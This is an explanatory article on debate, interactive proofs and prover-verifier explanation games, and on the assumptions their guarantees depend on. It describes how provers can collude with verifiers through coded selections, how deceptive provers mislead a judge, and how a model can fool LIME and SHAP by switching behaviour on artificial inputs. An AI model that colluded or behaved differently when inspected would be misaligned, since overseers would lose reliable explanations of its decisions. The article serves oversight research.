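# What interactive explanation and debate protocols must assume to give guarantees

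## Provers, verifiers and what counts as a guarantee

Interactive explanation and debate are two families of protocol meant to let a judge rely on answers from a more capable AI system. In an interactive explanation protocol, one or more AI agents pick out evidence for an answer, and another party uses it to judge the answer. In debate, two agents argue against each other before a judge. Researchers have proved that some of these protocols yield informative evidence or honest answers, but the proofs rest on assumptions about how well the agents play and how the pieces of evidence or argument depend on one another.

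Both families descend from the interactive proof, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A *prover* with great computing power, whom nobody has reason to trust, tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier has much less computing power, but follows the rules and may toss coins. The two exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two conditions that such an exchange has to meet:

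- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it talks to the intended prover.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whichever prover it talks to.

They call the system valid if ε_c + ε_s < 1. A verifier that ignored the prover and accepted everything with the same probability q would have ε_c = 1 − q and ε_s = q, which sum to 1, so a valid system must do better than this. Completeness only needs one good prover to exist, while soundness has to hold against every prover.

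*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example in its benchmark for language models. The prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a general certificate for this that the verifier could check quickly, so the verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a strong enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess and has an even chance of being caught. The probability that a false claim passes all of 23 rounds is 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. This guarantee depends on the prover not seeing the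 verifier's coin tosses.

### Evidence as part of an input

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to classification. The verifier, Arthur, must classify an input, such as an image, from a small part of it. A helpful prover, Merlin, sees the whole input and picks a part to lead Arthur to the right class, while a deceptive prover, Morgana, picks one to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur does not know which prover sent the part, and may answer "don't know".

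They call this part a *feature*. An image with d pixels is a list of values x = (x₁, …, x_d). A feature z is a set of positions and the values at them, and an image x contains z, written z ⊆ x, if it has the same values at those positions. An identical patch one pixel further to the left is therefore a different feature. The theory would also allow more abstract features, but treating features as partial inputs keeps the notation simple.

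With two classes, completeness now means that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's feature with probability at least 1 − ε_c in each class. Soundness means that Morgana's feature makes Arthur name the wrong class with probability at most ε_s in each class. "Don't know" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness, so an Arthur who never named a class would be perfectly sound but useless. The probabilities are over inputs drawn from a distribution, rather than over coin tosses on one fixed statement as in the classical definition, so one can estimate both errors on a test set.

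Accuracy alone would not show that the features mean anything. Turan's *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* gives an example with images of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. If Merlin showed Arthur the sea from every boat image and the sky from every island image, Arthur could classify every image correctly. Whenever Merlin selected the sea, the image would show a boat, but only half of all the images containing sea show boats. The feature would therefore be a private code between the two players, with no information about the class in itself. Morgana discourages such codes because she can exploit them, for instance by sending Arthur the sky from a boat image so that he classifies it as an island.

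Two quantities express what is wrong with the sea. The *precision* of a feature z taken from an input y is the probability that another input containing z belongs to the same class as y:

Pr(z; y) = P[c(x) = c(y) | z ⊆ x],

where c(x) is the class of x. Averaging this over inputs y, with z the feature M(y) that Merlin selects from each, gives Merlin's average precision, Pr(M). The sea has precision 0.5.

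*Mutual information* measures the same thing on a scale of uncertainty. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a choice between two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The mutual information of a feature is the entropy of the class before one knows anything, minus the entropy that remains once one knows that the input contains the feature:

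I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z ⊆ x).

Textbook definitions of mutual information usually average over the feature being present and being absent. Wäldchen and colleagues condition only on its presence, which suits an explanation because Arthur sees only features that are present. Their version can therefore be negative. If 90% of inputs belong to one of two classes, the prior entropy is about 0.47 bits. A feature that makes the classes equally likely raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the mutual information is about −0.53 bits.

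An inequality links the two quantities:

E[I(c; M(y))] ≥ H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)).

The expected mutual information of Merlin's features is at least the class entropy H(c) minus the binary entropy H_b of the average precision Pr(M). Given a feature of precision p, the two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, so the remaining entropy is H_b(p). Because H_b is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected remaining entropy is at most H_b(Pr(M)). Subtracting this from H(c) gives the bound.

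With two balanced classes, H(c) = 1 bit. If the average precision is 0.95, then H_b(0.95) = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29, so the features carry at least about 0.71 bits of a possible 1. At high precision, small gains raise this lower bound considerably, from 0.53 bits at a precision of 0.90 to 0.92 bits at 0.99.

These are averages, so they can hide bad features. A Merlin whose features have precision 1 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the rest also averages 0.95, but shows Arthur a worthless feature on one input in ten. Wäldchen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that, for any δ, a feature has precision at least 1 − δ with probability at least 1 − (1 − Pr(M))/δ. With an average of 0.95 and δ = 0.1, this guarantees a precision of at least 0.9 for only half of the inputs, which is rather weak.

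Precision is hard to measure directly in complex data, because a feature large enough to indicate the class rarely occurs twice in the same dataset, which leaves too few examples to count. Modelling the data distribution instead requires trusting the model. The Merlin-Arthur game avoids both problems because its bound lets us infer average precision from completeness and soundness, under conditions on the data and the provers.

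### Two provers before one judge

Debate also sets two provers against each other, but the judge hears both before deciding. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and each agent tries only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The exchange follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that if both players are strong, this path is evidence about the whole tree. With optimal play, debate can in theory settle questions far harder than the judge could check alone. The central claim, which the proposal treats as an empirical matter, is that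 lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the method needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

### What a proof can promise

Guaranteeing informative evidence is different from guaranteeing a correct answer. A bound on mutual information ensures that the features Merlin shows are, on average, good indicators of the class, but Arthur can still be wrong about a particular image. A guarantee of correct answers would allow Merlin to signal "boat" by showing the sea, as long as the signal worked. Neither guarantee explains how a model reached its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) openly accept this limit in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their protocol, a person questions a language model and counts only the checks that its claim passes, without seeing inside the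 model.

Proofs also differ in whether they cover every question or an average over many. An error rate of 1% over a distribution can mean that a system always fails on one question in a hundred, and a deceptive prover, or whoever chooses the questions, may well find that one. Zhang and colleagues bound the probability of accepting each false claim separately. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule that breaks any of them fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever argument the model gives for it. The guarantee comes from the organiser's random choice, so it needs no sample of typical schedules. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that machine learning training usually minimises expected loss, while classical soundness concerns the worst case, and that low expected loss implies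 low worst-case loss only when the problem is sufficiently regular.

A guarantee also depends on which provers the proof covers. Classical soundness covers provers with unlimited computing power; cryptographers call this statistical soundness. Chen and colleagues compare it with computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time but allows a faster verifier and fewer rounds in their protocols. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires the verifier to withstand only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. The paper's experiments at OpenAI settle for a low rate of false acceptances under a limited set of attacks. This seems a reasonable requirement for a verifier, but it offers no protection against stronger future models.

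Completeness has the same gap between the assumed prover and the actual one. When Shu and colleagues asked frontier models to act as provers in 40 multi-round tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in 21 on average over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9. In 8 of its failures, Sol found the right method but did not complete the proof. Human verifiers fall short as well. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. At 98% a round, the guarantee falls to about 67% after twenty rounds. Adding checks to keep out false claims therefore lowers the guaranteed probability of accepting true ones.

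### Optimal play and the order of moves

Most of the proofs describe their players in terms from game theory, which a small game can introduce. A prover can prepare an answer carefully or carelessly, and a verifier can check it or skip the check. The verifier gets 3 from a careful answer and 1 from a careless one, but 0 from a careless answer that fails the check. Checking subtracts 1 from the verifier's payoff. The prover gets 2 if the verifier accepts the answer, and taking care reduces the prover's payoff by 1. Each cell gives the verifier's payoff, then the prover's.

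| | Careful answer | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Skip the check | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The prover's best response is to be careful if the verifier checks and careless if the verifier skips. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other player does. Skipping is dominant for the verifier, because it gets 3 rather than 2 when the prover is careful and 1 rather than −1 when the prover is careless. If both choose at the same time, the verifier skips, the prover is careless, and the verifier gets 1. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

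Now suppose the verifier first commits to a strategy that the prover can see and the verifier cannot change. If the verifier commits to checking, the prover responds with care and the verifier gets 2. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to the best strategy given how the follower will respond. The verifier can do better by committing to check at random, slightly more than half the time. Care remains the prover's best response, and the verifier's payoff rises to nearly 2.5. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) contains a similar game, in which the leader gains by committing to a dominated strategy. Commitment can also hurt the leader. In matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) shows that a leader who has to announce heads or tails in advance gets −1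 instead of an expected 0.

*Optimal play* is the assumption that a player always finds the best available move, however much computation that takes. The assumption is trivial with four cells, but very strong for a Morgana who may choose any subset of an image's pixels, because each additional pixel doubles the number of moves.

The order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies determines whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a prover that always argues for "yes" and a verifier that tries to answer correctly. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If the two commit simultaneously, a complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The equilibria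 coincide with the complete and sound protocols only if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question.

Hammond and Adam-Day found that even this result holds only if the players' strategies are restricted. They recover the equivalence, with approximate equilibria, by scoring both players on the worst case instead of the average. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar equivalence when the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. They note that language models are only some of these functions, and that they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Their training procedure aims for an approximate, local equilibrium.

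## Earlier explanation games: independent features and optimal players

The explanation games that preceded the Merlin-Arthur classifier began with a helpful prover and no deceptive one. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together to predict beer ratings from written reviews. The prover, a selector, reads the whole review and picks a few words. The verifier, a classifier, has to predict the rating from those words alone. If z_t is 1 when the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise, the networks jointly minimise the average of

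(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The λ₁ term penalises long selections and the λ₂ term penalises scattered ones, so the networks should learn to select short phrases that suffice for the prediction. They are trained without labels showing which words matter. For ratings of a beer's appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based method.

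However, this objective doesn't require the selected words to be evidence. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector able to judge the review by itself can encode its verdict in what it selects. For example, it can show a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, even though nearly all reviews contain both. Merlin could use the sea and the sky in the same way. Any purely cooperative game is open to this kind of collusion if the selector is capable enough, because the code fully satisfies both players' objectives.

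Yu and colleagues also looked for collusion in trained networks. When Lei and colleagues' selector could make only very short selections, it tended to pick colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a review whose writer went on to praise a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of the reviews start with the colour, so the players could have divided the colours into a positive and a negative list. This is only suggestive, since colour may well be evidence of how good a beer looks. In a second, more convincing experiment, they gave the selector a prediction of the label, which makes a code easier to send. With 10% of the words selected, the classifier's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but the share of selected words that agreed with the human annotations fell from 86% to 68%.

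### An adversary with access to the same words

The same four researchers then added a deceptive prover. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, set up a separate game for each of two classes, 0 and 1. The game for class 0 has three players:

- The *factual generator* reads texts from class 0 and selects words to convince the discriminator that the text belongs to class 0.
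- The *counterfactual generator* reads texts from class 1 and selects words to convince the discriminator of the same thing, which is now false.
- The *discriminator* sees only the selected words z and estimates the probability d(z) that they came from the factual generator.

These are Merlin, Morgana and Arthur, restricted to one class. The discriminator minimises the usual loss for telling two sources apart,

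−P(Y=0) E[log d(g_f(X)) | Y=0] − P(Y=1) E[log(1 − d(g_c(X))) | Y=1],

where X is the text, Y its class, and g_f(X) and g_c(X) are the words that the factual and counterfactual generators select. The factual generator maximises E[h₀(d(g_f(X))) | Y=0] and the counterfactual generator maximises E[h₁(d(g_c(X))) | Y=1]. Here h₀ and h₁ are increasing functions that satisfy certain curvature conditions. In the experiments both are simply d itself, so each generator tries to make the discriminator's estimate as high as possible. The generators may select only a small part of the text.

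Chang and colleagues analyse the game by treating each text as a bag of words, recording only whether each word is present. Let P_i and Q_i be the fractions of class-0 and class-1 texts that contain word i. Let p_i be the fraction of class-0 texts in which the factual generator shows word i, and q_i the fraction of class-1 texts in which the counterfactual generator shows it. A generator can only show words that the text contains, so p_i ≤ P_i and q_i ≤ Q_i. Their Theorem 1 has two parts.

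1. Against an optimal discriminator, the counterfactual generator's best strategy is q_i = min(p_i, Q_i). It copies the factual generator's frequency for each word, as far as the texts of class 1 permit.
2. Given this reply, the factual generator's best strategy is to choose a set of words that are all more common in class 0 than in class 1, and to show each of them whenever it appears. The best set within the length limit maximises the expected value, over texts of class 0, of h(p(X_I | Y=0) / p(X_I)), where X_I records which words in the set I are present.

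If h is the logarithm, the quantity in part 2 is the class-0 portion of the standard mutual information between the chosen words and the class. The formula for the best set does not hold exactly if the length limit leaves room to show one more word only some of the time.

A two-word example shows why this discourages collusion. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. The word "bottle" appears in 60% of both positive and negative reviews, while "delicious" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The factual generator for the positive class may show an average of 0.6 words per review, which is enough to show one of the two words whenever it appears. Its payoff is the discriminator's average estimate on positive reviews.

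| Word the factual generator shows | How often it shows the word | How often the adversary can match it | Discriminator's estimate on seeing the word | Factual generator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| delicious | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.64 |

If the factual generator shows "bottle", the adversary shows it equally often and the discriminator can only guess. If the factual generator shows "delicious" in 60% of positive reviews, the adversary can show it in only 10% of negative reviews, because no others contain the word. When the discriminator sees "delicious", its estimate is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86, which is also the word's precision. When it sees nothing, its estimate is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31, so the average over positive reviews is 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.31 ≈ 0.64. The factual generator gains only if it shows "delicious" in more than 10% of positive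 reviews, because the adversary can match it up to that point. The adversary can also match commas and full stops, as it does "bottle", and Chang and colleagues conclude that their game does not suffer from collusion.

### What the proof needs

This conclusion holds under three strong assumptions. Words must occur independently within each class. The words that each generator shows must also be independent given the class, so a generator's decision to show "bad" cannot depend on whether the review contains "not". Finally, the players must be optimal. Part 1 assumes the best possible discriminator, and part 2 also assumes the best possible counterfactual generator.

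The proof uses independence to treat each word separately. The counterfactual generator's payoff is a sum over all possible selections, and each selection's probability is a product with one factor per word. Chang and colleagues differentiate this payoff with respect to q_j, the frequency of a single word j. When q_j = p_j, the factors for word j cancel from the discriminator's estimate. The estimate is then the same whether or not the word appears, so the derivative is zero whatever the generators do with the other words. Because the payoff is concave in q_j, it is highest at q_j = p_j, unless the cap Q_j keeps q_j below p_j.

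If words are correlated, the probability of a selection is no longer a product, so the terms no longer cancel. The caps on individual words also no longer describe what the adversary can do. Suppose half of the positive reviews contain both "not" and "bad" and the other half contain neither, while half of the negative reviews contain only "not" and the other half only "bad". Each word appears in half of the reviews in each class. By the formula in part 1, the adversary can match the frequency of both words, and part 2 excludes them as uninformative. But a review that contains both words must be positive. An adversary who shows every "not" and every "bad" in the negative reviews matches the frequency of each word but can never show the two together, so the discriminator isn't fooled.

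In this case, correlation excludes good evidence from the theorem's guarantee. Correlation can also make worthless evidence qualify, if the features are concentrated in a few inputs of one class and spread over many inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric feature correlation.

Chang and colleagues' experiments test the game outside the conditions of the theorem, because words in real reviews are often correlated and the generators were recurrent networks that read the whole text before selecting anything. The results were mostly good, but aroma was a clear exception in the beer reviews. For aroma, 50% of the selected words agreed with human annotations, against 71% for Lei and colleagues' method. For appearance, the figures were 76% and 72%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages on aroma often mix praise and criticism, which would penalise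 a method that looks for evidence on one side only. This seems plausible, but it can't be tested using the theorem.

The theorem can't help because it describes only the optimum. Suppose a trained counterfactual generator fools the discriminator on 5% of texts, and we don't know whether a better one would fool it on 10% or 40%. Theorem 1 gives no lower bound on the information in the selected words in any of these cases. Even with perfect players, it guarantees only the best words available within the length limit, and those might carry little information. Wäldchen and colleagues make three criticisms: the result isn't quantitative, it assumes that features are independent, and each feature is chosen without its context. The game would also be unnecessary in the one setting where the theorem applies, because, as they remark, one could model the data directly if the features really were independent.

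### Games in which a perfect verifier exists

Anil and colleagues don't need independent features, because their results concern the correctness of the verifier's answers rather than the information in the prover's messages. Their single prover, which always argues for "yes", plays both Merlin's part and Morgana's. They compare eight versions of the game, which differ in the order of moves and in when the players see the question. A complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium in only three of these: the two in which the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the one in which the players commit simultaneously before seeing it.

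The other five versions fail for two reasons. A verifier that knows the question before choosing its strategy can adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, without checking anything. A prover that commits first sends uninformative messages because revealing the answer would make its loss too large. Suppose the question is whether a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, is 1. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the bit, the verifier assigns zero probability to "yes" whenever the bit is 0, and the loss is infinite, whereas if the prover always sends the same message, the verifier can only assign one half, and the loss is 1 bit.

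When the verifier commits first, the equivalence between equilibria and protocols that are complete and sound depends on the assumption that a perfect verification rule exists. With some prover, this rule gives the right answer to every question, and no prover can make it accept a false claim. A verifier that commits to it has zero loss, because the prover's best response is to supply valid proofs wherever they exist. A verifier that gives any weight to a flawed rule has a positive loss on some question, so it is not in equilibrium, because it would do better by switching to the perfect rule.

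The argument fails without a perfect rule, because the verifier then has nothing to switch to. Wäldchen and colleagues observe that classification problems normally have no such rule. If the prover may show only a small part of an image, some images will have no part of that size that determines the class, and some parts will occur in both classes. They found no perfectly complete and sound strategies for the problems in their own experiments.

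Hammond and Adam-Day show how much the assumption excludes even for classical decision problems. If no prover can fool the verifier, the problem must belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a verifier can check quickly. Interactive proofs can handle far more, but only because they allow a small soundness error, meaning a small chance that a prover fools the verifier. Any valid protocol with a deterministic verifier has zero soundness error, so it can't go beyond NP.

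They also construct a small game in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium. The inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. With probability 5/8, the verifier accepts messages 1 and 2, and otherwise it accepts messages 0 and 1. A prover that sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones always gets true claims accepted. No strategy open to the prover gets a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, so the protocol is valid with errors ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 5/8. But on input 2, the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0. It can gain by deviating because the verifier is fallible. In Anil and colleagues' setting, the verifier is perfect, so the prover never gains by deviating.

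Even where a perfect rule exists, training has to find it. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent does so in a toy problem where the prover sees a bit and sends a token, and the verifier guesses the bit from the token. The prover cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, so token 1 is an unforgeable proof that the bit is 1, and the players only have to learn to use it. The result also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and that a small penalty keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. If the prover commits first instead, gradient descent leads it to send only meaningless tokens.

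Their other test was more demanding, although still small. Each 10 by 10 pixel image contained one plus sign, either red or blue, and the prover argued that it was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to say where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. The verifier still recognised every blue plus, and 99% of the plus signs it accepted as blue were blue. When a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover faced the same attack, none of the plus signs it accepted as blue were blue.

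This supports the case for training against an adversary, but it is weak evidence that training reliably reaches an equilibrium. The 99% comes from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier did best against such attacks, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. Anil and colleagues warn that little is known about approximate equilibria, and that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

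### A classifier for the leftover words

In the paper that described collusion, Yu and colleagues proposed a different remedy, without a deceptive prover. A second classifier receives the words that the selector left out and tries to predict the label from them. The selector is trained to make the main classifier succeed and the second one fail. If it gives the main classifier only a comma, all the real evidence remains in the leftover text, and the second classifier will use it to predict the label.

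They state three conditions for a good selection R from a text X with label Y, where R^c is the leftover text:

- *Sufficiency*: R predicts the label as well as the whole text does, so p(Y | R) = p(Y | X).
- *Comprehensiveness*: the leftover text is less informative by some margin h, so H(Y | R^c) ≥ H(Y | R) + h.
- *Compactness*: R has few words, in few separate pieces.

The selector's loss has a term for each condition. The term for comprehensiveness is max(L_p − L_c + h, 0), where L_p and L_c are the losses of the main and the leftover classifier. It is zero when the leftover classifier's loss exceeds the main classifier's by at least h. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection rule satisfying all three conditions is a global optimum, because such a rule minimizes each term separately. The proof again assumes optimal play, meaning that both classifiers are powerful enough to extract all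 the information in their input.

In practice the leftover classifier helped. On short reviews of a beer's appearance, a selector that knew the predicted label and had no opponent left out so much evidence that a separate classifier could predict the label from the remaining words with 86% accuracy. Training against the leftover classifier reduced this to 74% and lowered the main classifier's accuracy by less than two points. Guessing would give about 50%, so the selector still left out a good deal of evidence.

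The deeper problem is that a selection can satisfy all three conditions and still be worthless as evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with four film reviews, in which the selector uses the word "The" to mean "not". The following reviews work in the same way:

| Review | Class | Selected words | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is very good | positive | good | The film is very |
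| The film is not bad | positive | The … bad | film is not |
| The film is very bad | negative | bad | The film is very |
| The film is not good | negative | The … good | film is not |

The main classifier can learn that "good" and "The … bad" mean positive, and that "bad" and "The … good" mean negative, which makes it always right. The leftover classifier can only guess, since each leftover text occurs once in each class. The selections are also short. Yet every selected feature is contained in one positive and one negative review, so it has precision 0.5 and carries no information about the class. For example, "The … bad" is part of both "The film is not bad" and "The film is very bad".

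The trick depends on a word that reverses the meaning of another, which is a form of correlation. Neither "not" nor "good" determines the class by itself, but together they do. The selector splits such a pair between the two classifiers, so the leftover classifier never has both halves, and then gives the missing half to its partner classifier in code. A deceptive prover, Morgana, would expose this by showing Arthur only "good" from "The film is not good", which would make him classify the review as positive. She could mislead him in a similar way on each of the other three reviews.

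Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that selectors are likely to behave like this in real applications. They note that the worthless features overlap considerably with informative ones, and that a more careful objective might exclude the trick. The leftover design also pushes the selector to reveal all the evidence, whereas Merlin only has to reveal enough, so an auditor who wants to know every cue a classifier could have used might prefer it. But the accuracies of the two classifiers alone don't bound the information in the selected features.

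### Filling in the hidden part of an input

One could try to avoid games altogether and measure the quality of a feature directly. Many explanation methods keep part of an input, replace the rest with sampled values, and observe how the classifier responds. For an input x and a set of positions S, they estimate

ν(S) = E[f(y) | y_S = x_S],

the average output of the classifier f over inputs y that agree with x on S. Some of these methods search for a small S whose ν(S) is close to the classifier's output on the full input. Others compute *Shapley values*, which score each position i by how much ν changes on average when i joins a set of other positions.

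The condition y_S = x_S makes sampling difficult. Sampling the hidden positions correctly requires knowing how they depend on the visible ones, and nobody knows this for complex data. The simplest solution is to sample each hidden position independently, which is the same assumption that Chang and colleagues make about words. But this produces inputs unlike any real ones. Suppose an image is entirely black, and a method keeps some of its pixels and fills in the others with black or white at random. With only ten hidden pixels, the image stays entirely black in one of every 1,024 samples on average.

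Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an all-black image. If the method keeps a cat-shaped region of the image and fills the rest with noise, the outline of a cat appears and the classifier detects a cat. The method then reports strong evidence for a cat in an image that contained nothing. Realistic sampling would have filled the rest with black, so no outline would have appeared.

Unrealistic inputs also make manipulation possible. The explanation depends on how the classifier behaves on filled-in inputs, but people are only affected by how it behaves on real ones. A company could build a hiring model that discriminates by sex on real applications but switches to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, this way. The same trick would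 not work on Arthur, because he only sees parts of real inputs. Merlin could still try to hide discrimination by communicating in code, which Wäldchen and colleagues tested on census data.

A generative model can produce far more realistic samples because it learns from data how the parts of an image go together. But it also learns the accidental regularities of its training data, which may be the same ones that mislead the classifier. Suppose ships always appear on water in the training images, and a faulty classifier recognises ships only by the water. An explanation method keeps the ship and uses the generative model to fill in the rest. The model adds water, the classifier outputs "ship", and the method wrongly identifies the ship itself as sufficient evidence. Independent sampling might have revealed the fault by removing the water.

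The generative model is thus most likely to hide a bias that it shares with the classifier, which is the kind an explanation most needs to reveal. Anyone who relies on the explanation must trust that the generative model represents the true distribution, and Wäldchen and colleagues know of no method that bounds the model's error.

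## Asymmetric feature correlation in place of independence

Wäldchen and colleagues prove their guarantees without modeling the data or assuming that features are independent. Their min-max theorem instead assumes that Arthur and Morgana play optimally, but it holds however Merlin picks his features.

For a given Merlin M, Arthur fails on an input x if he doesn't name the right class from Merlin's feature, or if Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. Let ε_M be the lowest probability of failure that any Arthur A can achieve when Morgana, written M̂, plays as well as possible against him:

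ε_M = min_A max_M̂ P[A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)].

The classes are −1 and 1, so −c(x) is the wrong class, and an answer of 0 means "don't know". According to the theorem, there is a set D′ of inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε_M, on which Merlin's features have precision 1. This means that if x and y are both in D′ and x contains the feature M(y), then x and y belong to the same class.

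The proof is by contradiction. Let D′ be the set of inputs on which the best Arthur doesn't fail. Suppose D′ contained two inputs x and y from different classes, and x contained M(y). Since y is in D′, Arthur names the class of y when he sees M(y), and this is the wrong class for x. Morgana could therefore make him fail on x by showing him M(y), so x could not be in D′.

The argument does not assume that Arthur is optimal. Every Arthur has such a set D′, and a better Arthur has a larger one. Morgana must be perfect, because if she overlooked M(y) in x, Arthur would seem to succeed on x, and x would stay in D′ and lower the precision there.

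In the example of boats and islands, Merlin communicates in code. Suppose every image contains both sea and sky, and Merlin shows the sea if the image is of a boat and the sky if it is of an island. If Arthur takes either feature as a sign of one class, Morgana can fool him on every image of the other class by showing that feature. With balanced classes, he fails on half of the images at best, so ε_M = 0.5. D′ could then consist of all the boats and no islands. Every feature has precision 1 in a set with only one class, so the theorem holds but doesn't show that Merlin's features are informative.

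A perfect Morgana must be able to try every feature of an input, which is feasible if inputs have few parts. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census data that describe each person by 14 attributes, such as education and working hours. If a feature consists of seven attributes, each person has 3,432 features. Allowing smaller features as well raises the number to 9,907. For ten thousand people, Morgana would have to query Arthur about a hundred million times, which takes little compute if Arthur is a small neural network. Data of this size are common in recruitment and criminal justice, where explanations are important. The search is infeasible for images, because there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit.

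### Fish and fruits

A bound over all inputs, such as Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_M, is false, though it would be more useful than a statement about a subset. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 images of six different fish and six different fruits, where each feature is a single fish or fruit.

| Image | Number of images | Class | Merlin shows | Arthur answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fish | 6 | 1 | the fish | 1 |
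| All six fruits | 1 | 1 | a fruit | −1 (wrong) |
| One fruit | 6 | −1 | the fruit | −1 |
| All six fish | 1 | −1 | a fish | 1 (wrong) |

Arthur takes any fish as evidence for class 1 and any fruit as evidence for class −1. He fails only on the two crowded images, so ε_M = 2/14 = 1/7. No other Arthur does better, because to stop Morgana from fooling him on the image with six fish, he would have to reject all six as evidence, and he would then fail on the six images with a single fish.

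Yet no individual fish reveals the class. A trout, for example, would appear in two images, alone in one from class 1 and with the other five fish in one from class −1. Its precision is therefore 0.5, as is that of every other fish and fruit. Merlin's average precision is 0.5 and his features carry no information about the class, although Arthur classifies six of the seven images correctly.

Here D′ consists of the 12 images with a single object. In these images, a fish always means class 1 and a fruit always means class −1. All six fish have low precision because of the same crowded image, so removing it makes them all perfectly informative. With n fish and n fruits, the dataset would have 2n + 2 images and ε_M would be 1/(n + 1), while the precision would stay at 0.5. For n = 99, Arthur fails on only 1% of the images, but Merlin's features are still uninformative over the whole dataset.

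An observer can't tell from the exchange whether an image belongs to D′. When Merlin shows the trout from the crowded image and Arthur answers "class 1", the exchange looks exactly like one in which Arthur is right. The theorem guarantees only that such exceptions are rare.

One could object that Merlin's explanations are quite good here, and for fish I think that is right. Of the seven images that contain any fish, six belong to class 1, so "contains a fish" has a precision of 6/7. Someone who looked at many of Merlin's choices would notice the fish and learn something true. But this depends on the features having something in common that people recognise. If Merlin used a hundred unrelated pixel patterns in the same way, there would be no concept to notice.

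Adversarial games of a different design have the same weakness. In Yu and colleagues' game, a second classifier receives whatever the selector leaves out. If the selector picks the only fish in an image, no fish remains, so the second classifier can recognise the class only in the two crowded images. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that any information bound for that game would also have to account for this pattern.

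### Defining κ

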